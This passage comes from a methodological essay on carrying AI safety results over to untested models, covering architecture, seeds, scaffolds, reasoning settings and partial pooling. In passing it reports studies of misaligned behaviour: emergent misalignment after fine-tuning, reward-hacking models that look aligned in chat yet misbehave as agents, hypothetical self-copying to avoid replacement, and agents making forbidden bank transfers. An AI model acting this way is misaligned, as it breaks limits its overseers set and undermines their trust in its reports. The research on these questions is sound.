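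Whether parameter count or capability modifies an effect affects which study a company should rely on. Suppose its new 30-billion-parameter model is as capable as an older model with 300 billion. The best guide is a study of other 30-billion-parameter models if parameter count modifies the effect, and a study of the older model if capability does. Researchers can tell which one does only by testing models that match on one measure and differ on the other.

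The real modifier may be a property other than size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after they adjusted for size, but they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

### Nine seeds of four models

Two models with the same architecture, size and data end up with different weights if their random seeds differ. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined what stays the same across nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, which have 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

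It concerned attention heads, components that control how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Trott calls heads that take it mainly from the token immediately before 1-back heads. For a given sentence, let A(i, j) be the share of a head's attention that goes from token i to token j. The head's score is the average of A(i, i − 1) over every token after the first. Trott computed this score for every head at 16 points in training.

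In all four sizes, 1-back heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Such correlations are bound to be high when every curve starts low and rises, so the shared onset at about 1,000 steps is stronger evidence of consistent timing. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

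The heads' position varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and the layer varied even more between models of different sizes. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job after retraining.

Trott therefore asks what it means for two models to contain "the same" circuit (a group of components that together perform a function) and proposes five axes on which circuits can correspond.

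| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, so that disabling either one changes behaviour similarly |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth in the network |
| Relational | connect to other components in a similar way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations |

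Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives induction heads as a promising case. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They perform the same function in many models, form at similar times and relative depths, and work with similar partners. Trott knows of no test on the configurational axis.

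Trott's 1-back study measured where the heads direct attention but did not disable them to see what would change, so it does not establish that a treatment applied to these heads would have the same effect in each model. The results do suggest that researchers should define such a treatment by 1-back score rather than by position. "Disable the head with the highest 1-back score" at least picks out a comparable component in each model, while "disable head 2 of layer 4" would not carry over even to another seed.

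Seeds can also change the measured effect of a treatment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code lowered alignment by 3.1 points with one fine-tuning seed and by 4.4 with the other. The difference between those seeds is larger than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B, which was 1.0 points with one seed and 1.2 with the other. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed per model and dataset, and note that their confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds. Small differences in their table, such as the one between the two Qwen3 models, may therefore be due to chance.

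### Dense, mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

Studies that apply the same treatment to different architectures are hard to find. Research on emergent misalignment comes close, but in each comparison something else differs along with the architecture.

Schreiber and Goldstein mention earlier work in which mixture-of-experts models were less vulnerable to harm from fine-tuning. Their two clearest cases of such harm, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, are both of this type, and they infer that size matters more than architecture. But they tested no open dense model above 70 billion parameters. Their results therefore cannot show whether a dense model with 235 billion parameters would have behaved the same way, or whether a very large mixture-of-experts model is vulnerable because of its size or its design.

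Domingues and colleagues' study includes one model that is only partly a transformer, the attention-based architecture that most language models use. In that model, Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 use a state-space mechanism of the kind introduced with the Mamba architecture, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text. Fine-tuning on the 13 datasets barely changed the model's misalignment rate, which went from 13.5% to 13.7%.

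The architecture may have made the model resistant or weakened the treatment. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA fine-tuning, which did not change the mechanism that passes information between tokens in the 48 state-space layers. The same settings therefore changed less of this model than of the others. A third possibility is that newer models resist the treatment for other reasons, since the other recent release in the study, Gemma-4-31B, had the second-smallest effect. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3.8-27B's weights would help separate these explanations. If misalignment then appeared, the LoRA setup probably caused the null result.

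### When models do not share variables

Differences in architecture cause a deeper problem for selection diagrams, because their variables have to exist in both the study and the target. A dense model has no experts and no router to choose between them, and a pure state-space model has no attention heads. If a study measured the effect of disabling an attention head, the corresponding effect in a pure state-space model, P*(y | do(x)), is undefined rather than just unknown, because there is no head to disable.

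Causal abstraction, a theory of how a detailed causal model relates to a simpler one, offers a possible way round this. Felekis and colleagues give its central definition. A map τ turns the detailed variables into the simpler ones, and a map ω turns each intervention on the detailed model into one on the simpler model. The abstraction is exact if, for every intervention ι considered,

τ(detailed model after ι) = simpler model after ω(ι)

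where both sides are probability distributions. Several detailed variables may merge into one, and others may drop out.

Suppose two heads, H₁ and H₂, pass on information about the previous token, and behaviour depends only on their sum, T = H₁ + H₂. Setting the heads to 1 and 0 then has the same effect as setting them to 0 and 1, so T can replace both. If a state-space model passes on the same information in some other way, T may exist there too, and researchers could draw a selection diagram with T in place of the heads. But if behaviour depends on H₁ + 2H₂, the two settings give the same T but different behaviour, so T is not a valid replacement. Trott's functional axis is a natural place to start looking for such variables. This use of abstraction is a proposal derived from the definition, and no experiment described here has tried it on two architectures.

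Felekis and colleagues' own method still requires shared variables. It searches for a single map that carries the study's results under every intervention over to the target. If no exact map exists, it uses an approximate one and calculates an interval around each predicted effect.

The interval depends on how far researchers assume the mechanisms may differ. In the simplest linear case, if one unit of treatment raises the outcome by 5 in the study and researchers assume that this coefficient differs by at most 2 in the target, the effect there lies between 3 and 7. Researchers can derive such an interval even in Bareinboim and Pearl's smallest non-transportable diagram, where a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome and S points at the outcome. They can also derive one without any data from the target.

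In a test on real data, the results depended heavily on the assumed limit. Felekis and colleagues used data from other streams to predict how tree cover affects oxygen levels in one urban stream, and compared the predictions with values calculated from a fitted model. The streams' environments differed by 1.165 on the method's scale. When the researchers chose the limit by how well the map matched the target's observational data, they got 0.2, and the narrower of their two intervals missed the correct value at all four levels of tree cover. With a limit of 2 or more, that interval contained the correct value at every level.

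The method so far handles only linear models, and Felekis and colleagues did not test it on AI systems. To use it for a finding about language models, researchers would first need to identify variables that the two language models share, and then justify a limit on how much the mechanisms connecting those variables could differ between them.

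## Deployment setup

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model with different data or a different architecture, but they can much more easily run the same weights with and without tools, or under ten different system prompts. They can therefore test experimentally whether a feature of the deployment setup modifies a treatment's effect. Any difference they find cannot come from pretraining or size, because the weights are identical.

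The simplest such test is a two-by-two factorial experiment. Suppose the treatment is a system prompt against cheating, and the setup may or may not include web access. Researchers run the model in all four combinations and calculate

interaction = (effect with web access) − (effect without web access)

If the prompt lowers cheating by 20 points without web access and by 5 points with it, the interaction is 15 points, and an estimate from one setup is wrong for the other. Six yes-or-no features make 64 setups. Researchers can set every feature at random for each run and estimate the main interactions from all the runs together, instead of testing each setup thoroughly. Once a feature varies within the study, they can adjust for it and no longer need the contextual exclusion restriction to hold for that feature.

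Outsiders can do this even on closed models, as far as the developer's interface allows. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare groups of agents with a visible leader, a hidden one or none, each under two versions of the alignment instructions. The experiment used only one model because Llama 3.3 70B could not do the task in a pilot. Its results may therefore not hold for another model, even if they hold in all six combinations.

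### Reasoning on and off

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the clearest example of an interaction between a treatment and a deployment setting. The treatment was fine-tuning on medical advice, and the share of advice that was subtly harmful ranged from none to all. Kaplan then asked the models, among other things, whether they would take options that expanded their own resources or role, and whether they would comply with harmful requests.

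Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, behaved worse as the harmful share rose. Until the harmful share exceeded three quarters, Qwen3.5-9B, which does reason first, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. But when Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning and asked again, the same trained model gave steadily worse answers as the share grew.

Much of the difference between the two models came from the reasoning setting, which a company might change to save money. Someone who had tested both models only in their default setups could have concluded that the model family modifies the effect. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide about half as much, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate.

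The interaction may differ in other models. Kaplan cites an earlier experiment by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice and still got misaligned answers with reasoning on. They did not test the same model with reasoning off, so their result does not show how much reasoning affected the misalignment.

The setup can also modify the effect of training meant to improve a model. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat in coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it acted as an agent.

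### Six models and three scaffolds

Agent software, often called a scaffold, controls what text a model receives and what happens to its output. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the largest factorial test of scaffolds described here. The preregistered test crossed six models with four setups and four benchmarks, and yielded 60,112 scored answers after exclusions.

The benchmarks measured social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). In the baseline setup, the model answered each question directly. A ReAct scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. A map-reduce scaffold split each question into sub-questions,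 answered them in separate model calls, and combined the results.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. The changes under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

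These averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives safe answers without a scaffold and the change under map-reduce, in percentage points.

| Model | All benchmarks, direct | Change | Sycophancy only, direct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
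| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | – | – |

Gemini has no sycophancy result because Gringras discovered that an older Gemini model had answered those requests. Averaged over the other five models, map-reduce changed the sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, which is a poor prediction of the change in either Opus or Llama. Opus had the best score when the models answered directly, but fell behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral under map-reduce.

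Models and benchmarks with higher direct scores tended to lose more under map-reduce (a rank correlation of −0.41). This is only weak evidence that the starting rate is an effect modifier, because high scores have more room to fall and the change is calculated from the direct score. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, which may have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus's results, map-reduce still lowered the average score by 5.6 points.

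### The missing answer options

Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, but the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. In a sample of traced runs, the options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that split the question, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. Most workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and a final call had to match their answers to the options.

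To measure this effect, Gringras gave the options back to every worker for 200 bias and misconception questions. This recovered 91% of the loss in Opus, 66% in DeepSeek, 63% in Mistral and 40% in GPT-5.2, but none of the smaller loss in Llama 4. Much of the apparent harm from delegating work therefore came from how the scaffold converted the questions. The rest may have several causes, since restoring the options also changed the workers' prompts.

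Answer format affects results even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

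A program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect changes in both behaviour and measurement. They also don't explain the map-reduce result on their own, because open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while map-reduce lowered them. Perhaps the final call lost information when it turned free text back into a choice.

Which model looks safest can depend on the question format. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led in open-ended form, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. Rankings also depended on the benchmark, as GPT-5.2 came last of the five models on multiple-choice BBQ despite its first place on multiple-choice sycophancy.

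### Shares of variance and a wide interval

Gringras calculated how much of the variation in the 60,112 scores each factor explained. The benchmark accounted for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The interaction between model and benchmark explained another 1.9%, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5%.

Scaffolds can still do harm, even though their main effect explains only 0.5% of the variance. If a scaffold adds 20 points to half of the models and subtracts 20 from the others, its average effect is zero, so it explains no variance as a main effect. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups differed by 47.5 points. The benchmark's share is large mostly because models pass some benchmarks far more often than others. This is little evidence of whether an effect carries over, which depends on the interactions.

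Gringras also asked whether one overall safety score could rank the models reliably. The generalizability coefficient, G, compares stable differences between models with differences that depend on the scaffolds and benchmarks in the test. With four of each, the standard formula is

G = σ²(models) / [σ²(models) + σ²(model–scaffold)/4 + σ²(model–benchmark)/4 + σ²(rest)/16]

A value of 1 would mean that other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind would give the models the same relative scores. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the overall score may be very unreliable or quite reliable. The interval is wide largely because the calculation includes only five models, which tens of thousands of answers cannot make up for. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58.

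An earlier forum post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, drew a stronger conclusion from the first version of the data. In that version, G was 0.000, the benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance, and the scaffold explained 0.4%. Gringras called reporting each benchmark separately a mathematical necessity. The revised paper replaces these figures and concludes only that the data do not justify basing deployment decisions on a single score.

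### Instructions inside a scaffold

Two scaffolds with the same structure can have different effects because of the prompts inside them. Gringras compared review chains that all made four calls to the model but gave different instructions. Neutral instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points in every model. Instructions to look hard for bias lowered scores in all six models, by 2.3 points in Opus and 22.0 in Mistral. Many models began to answer that a passage didn't contain enough information to tell who had done something, even when it did.

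Instructions to look hard for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models. The gain was 0.4 points in Opus, which already scored 98.3%, and 18.7 points in Llama 4. Each effect had the same direction in every model tested, but its size varied. Gringras presents these results as descriptive, without the planned significance tests.

A system prompt can also interfere with the scaffold. Gringras tried a Recursive Language Model, a scaffold in which a model passes parts of its task to further model calls. GPT-5.2 stopped using the scaffold's functions in all ten cases when it received a benchmark's restrictive system prompt. An experiment that varied only the system prompt or only the scaffold could not have detected this interaction.

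### Same payoffs, different text

Rewording a task can change a model's behaviour even when nothing that should affect the decision has changed, as happened with the reworded personas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, measured this with seven tasks from experimental economics, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away. For each task, they wrote 40 descriptions that differed in story and style but had the same rules, options and payoffs.

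They varied the payoffs at random and recorded the model's choices. They fitted a linear regression on some of the descriptions to predict the choice from the payoffs. They then applied it to a description they had left out and compared it with a regression fitted on that description. If the model's choices depend only on the payoffs, the two regressions should agree, apart from chance differences.

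Their score is the total variation distance between P, the joint distribution of predictions and actual choices under the borrowed regression, and Q, the same distribution under the target's own regression:

TV(P, Q) = the largest possible |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, for any scoring rule f between 0 and 1

A distance of 0 means no such rule could tell the two apart, and 1 means some rule separates them completely. The distance was 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.325 for GPT-4.1-nano, 0.328 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B, an average of 0.349. It varied much more across tasks than across models.

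| Task | What the player decides | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest | Which number to pick, given others' likely picks | about 0.20 |
| Normal form | Which move to make in a two-by-two game | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pot | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How to split a sum if the other player can refuse | 0.480 |
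| Dictator | How much to give away | 0.525 |
| Trust | How much to entrust to another player | 0.525 |

Behaviour carried over best in the most numerical task and worst in tasks that bring fairness or cooperation to mind. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell most in normal-form games, by 80%, but rose by 21% in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, scored close to the best of the other models in the three tasks where Dong and colleagues tested it.

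The distance can be large even when the text does not modify the effect of the payoffs. Suppose each extra dollar in the pot raises a model's offer by 40 cents under every description, but one description also adds a dollar to every offer. The effect of a larger pot then carries over exactly, but the predicted offers are off by a dollar. The measure also sorts predictions into bins, so $4.90 and $5.10 can count as no more alike than $0 and $10. Researchers interested in effects would do better to compare the regression slopes.

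### Answers about a situation and actions in it

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to show what an agent built on the same model would do. For example, a questionnaire might ask whether a model would secretly copy itself if it were told that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow. A real agent would have to work out that it was being replaced from an email mixed in with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself.

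Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and one acting as an agent. An agent receives a long stream of information instead of a short summary, assembles its own actions instead of choosing from a list, and responds to the results of earlier actions. Its scaffold may also add memory and planning. Using a questionnaire to predict an agent's behaviour means assuming that behaviour stays the same despite these differences, and that the model can and will report accurately what it would do. As evidence that behaviour may change, they cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and the question open.

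They class the problem as one of construct validity, which is right if researchers report questionnaire answers as a measure of how safely an agent acts. In Esterling and colleagues' terms, β has the wrong label, because saying and doing are different outcomes. A transport formula cannot fix that, because it adjusts the distribution of one outcome without turning it into another. If researchers measure actions in both the study and the target, and only the scaffold or the situation differs, the problem is external validity. Questionnaires could be useful if their results predicted agents' actions across many models, but researchers would have to measure both to find out.

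Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) show in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* how easily the two problems mix. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to move money in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They kept the prompts and rules the same and varied only access to the transfer tool. Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of cases of any one type. With the tool, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral's figures were 0% and 76%.

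The experiment isolates tool access well, but the measured outcome also changes. A model without the tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so Yu and colleagues compare advice in one condition with actions in the other. They could have asked the model without the tool to write the exact transfer command it would issue, and counted forbidden commands in both conditions. Any remaining difference would be an effect of tool access on the same outcome.

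### Sampling, precision and settings nobody recorded

There is less evidence on whether sampling settings and numerical precision modify effects. *Invisible Orchestrators* ran most of its experiment at a temperature of 0.9, which makes a model's answers fairly random, and repeated nine runs at 0.3. All nine used the same combination of leadership and instructions, out of six in the experiment, so they can show whether temperature changes behaviour in that combination but not whether it changes the difference between combinations.

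Researchers who use a hosted model may not know its settings. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran two open models through a hosting company, fixed the temperature and maximum length, and left the other sampling settings at the company's defaults. It did not record the exact model version, numerical precision or hardware. The software also added a no-thinking instruction to Qwen's system prompt, even in the condition without a safety prompt, so Qwen never ran with an empty system prompt.

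Small differences in scoring can look like effects of the setup. According to Gringras's forum post, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same model the same maths test in late 2024 and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they extracted the answers and how long they let the model write. Gringras made a similar mistake when comparing commercial agent frameworks. A program that searched for answer letters counted the word "I" as an answer, which inflated the gap between two frameworks from 15 points to 48.

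### When a new setup changes the treatment

A setup change leaves the treatment the same if the model receives the same intervention and only the surrounding conditions differ. For example, turning off reasoning after Kaplan's fine-tuning does not change the treatment, because the training has already happened and the weights stay the same. The reasoning setting is then an effect modifier, and researchers can transport the result by using the effect measured at the target's setting.

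If the new setup changes what the intervention delivers, it creates a different treatment. Suppose a company puts a prompt against cheating into a scaffold that passes work to further model calls. In Gringras's pilot, one such scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, did not pass the system prompt to those further calls, so the company's prompt would reach only part of a system like that. A weaker effect there would not show that the scaffold makes models less responsive to the prompt. Researchers can check whether the prompt reaches every call by logging each call's full input, as Gringras recommends.

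| Treatment | Change in setup | Is it the same treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | Reasoning switched off afterwards | Yes |
| System prompt against cheating | Web access added | Yes, if the prompt is unchanged and still reaches every call |
| System prompt against cheating | Scaffold drops the prompt from some calls | No |
| Adding a review step | New review instructions | No |
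| Giving a model tools | Different tools | No |

The answer also depends on how researchers define the treatment. If the treatment is using this map-reduce software, losing the answer options is part of the treatment, and the 7.3-point drop is a fair estimate of its effect for those models and benchmarks. If the treatment is dividing a task among several workers, the lost options are a flaw in one version of it, and the drop may be a poor guide to the effect of a scaffold that keeps them. A company with its own software needs the broader definition and evidence from several scaffolds that divide tasks in different ways.

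## Few models, undisclosed recipes and targets outside the tested range

Pretraining data, post-training, size, architecture and deployment setup can each modify a treatment's effect, but knowing this is not enough to predict the effect in an untested model. Even if each of the five had only two values, such as small and large for size, there would be 2⁵ = 32 kinds of model. The five models in the sycophancy study could cover at most five kinds. If Kouremetis and colleagues' 22 models were spread at random over the 32 kinds, about half the kinds would still have no model.

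Researchers can manage with fewer models if they assume that each modifier shifts the effect by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the others:

effect = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₃z₃ + b₄z₄ + b₅z₅

Each z is 0 or 1, which leaves six numbers to estimate, and 22 models might be enough for that. The assumption fails if, say, reinforcement learning weakens the effect only in large models. Estimating the six numbers also requires models in which the five characteristics vary separately, but in real models they often change together.

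### Modifiers that move together

Newer models are often larger than older ones and have usually had more reinforcement learning. Suppose researchers test an anti-cheating prompt on eight models and get these hypothetical results.

| Models | Size | Reinforcement learning | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older ones | Small | None | −20 points |
| Four newer ones | Large | Extensive | −8 points |

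They want to predict the effect in a new small model that has had extensive reinforcement learning. If greater size weakens the effect, the prediction is −20. If reinforcement learning weakens it, the prediction is −8, and if each accounts for half the weakening, it is −14. All three explanations fit the eight results perfectly, and testing a hundred more models of the same two kinds would not help to choose between them.

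The experiment may be flawless because the researchers controlled the assignment of the prompt, but they did not control which models were large. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social science experimenters, warns that a characteristic researchers observe but don't control may be correlated with an unseen one that causes the difference in effects.

The guide adds that generalizing is mainly prediction, so extrapolating from observed characteristics is often reasonable if theory gives no sign of confounding. Someone asking about another large, new model with extensive reinforcement learning can use −8 without knowing which of the two characteristics matters. The confounding becomes a problem when the two characteristics don't go together in the target as they did in the tested models, as with the small new model.

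Comparisons of published models have a similar problem. König and colleagues call calendar time a prominent confounder. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but it is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from their architectures, because over the same years developers also trained more on material resembling the benchmarks. Researchers could compare only models released within a few months of each other, which controls for release date but leaves few models in each comparison. They could adjust for the training data instead if they knew it. Developers often keep the data mix secret even when they publish the weights, and for closed models they routinely withhold the number of parameters too.

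Public scores also depend on what developers choose to publish. König and colleagues cite evidence from Singh and colleagues that some labs test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Suppose ten variants are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, while the score from a lab that tests a single variant will not be inflated in this way. If the labs that test many variants also favour a certain architecture, that architecture will look better than it is.

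In a causal graph, the decision to publish is a common effect of the lab's testing practice and chance variation in the score. Looking only at published scores conditions on that common effect, which creates a noncausal association between the two. Selective reporting could also bias experiments on treatments. If a developer tried a safety method on ten models and reported only the three where it worked best, a transport formula would carry an exaggerated effect to the target.

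### What regressions over public models recover

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, examined how much public models can reveal despite these problems. They collected 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, recorded what developers had documented about each one's architecture and data mix, and fitted regressions to predict benchmark scores. Because many developers had published little about their data, the researchers also had each model generate thousands of texts without a prompt and used the kinds of text it produced as a clue to its training data. For models with a known data mix, the share of web text in these samples correlated at 0.92 with the share in the training data.

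Adding these features to parameter and training-token counts reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. Most of the influential features other than scale concerned training data. For example, models trained on more than about 20% to 25% code tended to do better at programming and worse at language tasks.

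This is still a correlation, so Liu and colleagues tested it by pretraining models with 460 million parameters on different data mixes. The results largely agreed with the regression, except that one measure of truthfulness did not fall steadily as the share of web text rose. It is sensible to use public models to identify what might matter and then test it with an experiment. But this experiment covered only one small model size and 10 billion training tokens, so applying its result to a large model means transporting it again.

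Liu and colleagues also looked for one kind of publication bias by checking whether noisier estimates of an architectural feature's benefit were also larger. They estimated what a perfectly precise study would find, and in that estimate three popular features still had a small benefit, adding between 0.015 and 0.034 to accuracy. They acknowledge that no such check can account for models that developers trained and never released.

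The regression is of little use outside the tested range. It consists of decision trees, which group models by thresholds and make one prediction for each group. If the top group is "more than 50 billion parameters", a model with 100 billion and one with 10 trillion get the same prediction unless they differ in something else. Liu and colleagues say that their method interpolates and does not extrapolate, and that few of their models exceed 50 billion parameters. The regression also predicts scores rather than treatment effects, and a data mix that raises a model's score may not change its response to a treatment.

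Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, studied far more models, but these came from few base models. They used a public leaderboard with 4,576 entries and could identify the base model for 3,360 of them. A base model influences every score of the models fine-tuned from it, so two skills can be correlated across the leaderboard just because some base models are better at both.

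The researchers dealt with this by analysing each base model's descendants separately. Of the eight most common base models, five had descendants whose scores varied in much the same pattern, while the scores of descendants of the other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, varied differently. When Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B and then estimated them, they made smaller errors using only that base model's descendants than using the whole leaderboard.

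For the four base models that fitted together best, they inferred a causal chain from general ability to instruction following to advanced maths. They then fine-tuned several base models on examples from IFEval, a test of instruction following. The table shows the scores before and after.

| Base model | Instruction following | Advanced maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
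| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

The large gains in the middle column are hard to interpret because the training examples came from the same benchmark as the test. The last column is more informative. The same fine-tuning helped the two Qwen models at maths and did nothing for Llama or Gemma, although those two had improved most at following instructions. In a blog post about the study, Jin and colleagues also mention a maths gain for Llama-3-8B, but the paper's figures show none.

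Jin and colleagues conclude that the effect of fine-tuning can differ substantially between base models, and that evaluators should name the exact checkpoints to which a result applies. They limit their causal claims to four base models. When they added two smaller ones, the link from general ability to instruction following became less stable, while the link to maths held up better. These findings help someone whose target model descends from a base model in the study. A new base model has no tested descendants, so an analysis that controls for the base model provides no estimate to transport to it.

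### What each remedy assumes

Researchers have several ways to make up for having few models or missing information, and each needs its own assumption.

| Remedy | What researchers do | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs or factorial training runs | Change one characteristic at a time, or several independently | Modifiers act in the target as they do in the models trained for the experiment |
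| Partial pooling | Pull each model's estimate towards the group's average | Apart from known differences, the target is like another draw from the group |
| Bounds and sensitivity analysis | Report a range of possible effects | The target differs from the tested models by no more than a stated amount |
| Mechanistic knowledge | Work out how the treatment produces its effect | The same mechanism operates in the target |
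| A small experiment on the target | Measure the effect roughly | The test resembles the real use of the treatment |

In the example of the eight models, testing one small model with extensive reinforcement learning would help distinguish the two possible modifiers. An effect near −8 would suggest that the modifier is reinforcement learning, and one near −20 would suggest that it is size. Researchers who can train their own models can vary the modifiers independently, and they do not need all 32 combinations of five two-valued modifiers. A fractional factorial design needs only eight models, chosen so that each modifier takes each value in four of them and no two modifiers are correlated. These eight can reveal more about the modifiers than 22 models that happened to be available.

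The design can use so few models only because it assumes that each modifier shifts the result by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. If two modifiers interact, researchers can mistake their joint influence for that of a third. Researchers can also usually afford such experiments only with small models, so the models labeled "large" in the design may still be far smaller than the target. Matched pairs, such as a base model and its post-trained version, are cheaper because developers have already trained them, but each pair tests a modifier in only one model family.

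### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between treating every model separately and averaging them all. Suppose that effects vary between models around a mean μ with standard deviation v, and that researchers measure an effect of y in one model with standard error s. The partly pooled estimate is

w y + (1 − w) μ, where w = v² / (v² + s²)

A noisy measurement gets a small weight, so the estimate moves towards the average. An untested model has no y at all. Its estimate is simply μ, and the useful output is the uncertainty around it. In the sycophancy study, the average change in the flip rate was about −5 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. With only five models, a standard 95% interval for a sixth runs from roughly −32 to +22 points. (It is somewhat too wide, because the 9 includes measurement noise.)

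Gelman and Bareinboim disagreed about this approach in their 2012 exchange, *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*. Gelman argued that experimental results from one population can always help estimate an effect in another if the two are somehow connected. He saw the practical question as what information distinguishes the cases, and thought that how much to pool should depend on the variation between groups.

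Bareinboim objected that nobody had shown how to use such a model to distinguish transportable effects from those that are not. He invited Gelman's readers to try it on the language-skill example from Los Angeles and New York. He also pointed out that when the data cannot determine an effect, an interval of values remains possible however large the sample, and which of them look likely in a Bayesian analysis depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. Gelman answered that he found real applications more convincing than toy examples, and cared less about guarantees of unbiasedness than about pooling as well as possible.

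Whether partial pooling or a selection diagram is more helpful depends on the target. For a sixth open model of three to four billion parameters, partial pooling gives a wide but reasonable interval, while someone who insisted on a complete selection diagram probably couldn't draw any conclusion. For a large commercial model, however, the five results contain no information about what happens above four billion parameters. A multilevel model can include size, but the trend beyond that point must be assumed, for example to be a straight line. The interval may look just as precise if that assumption is wrong, which is Bareinboim's complaint.

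### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

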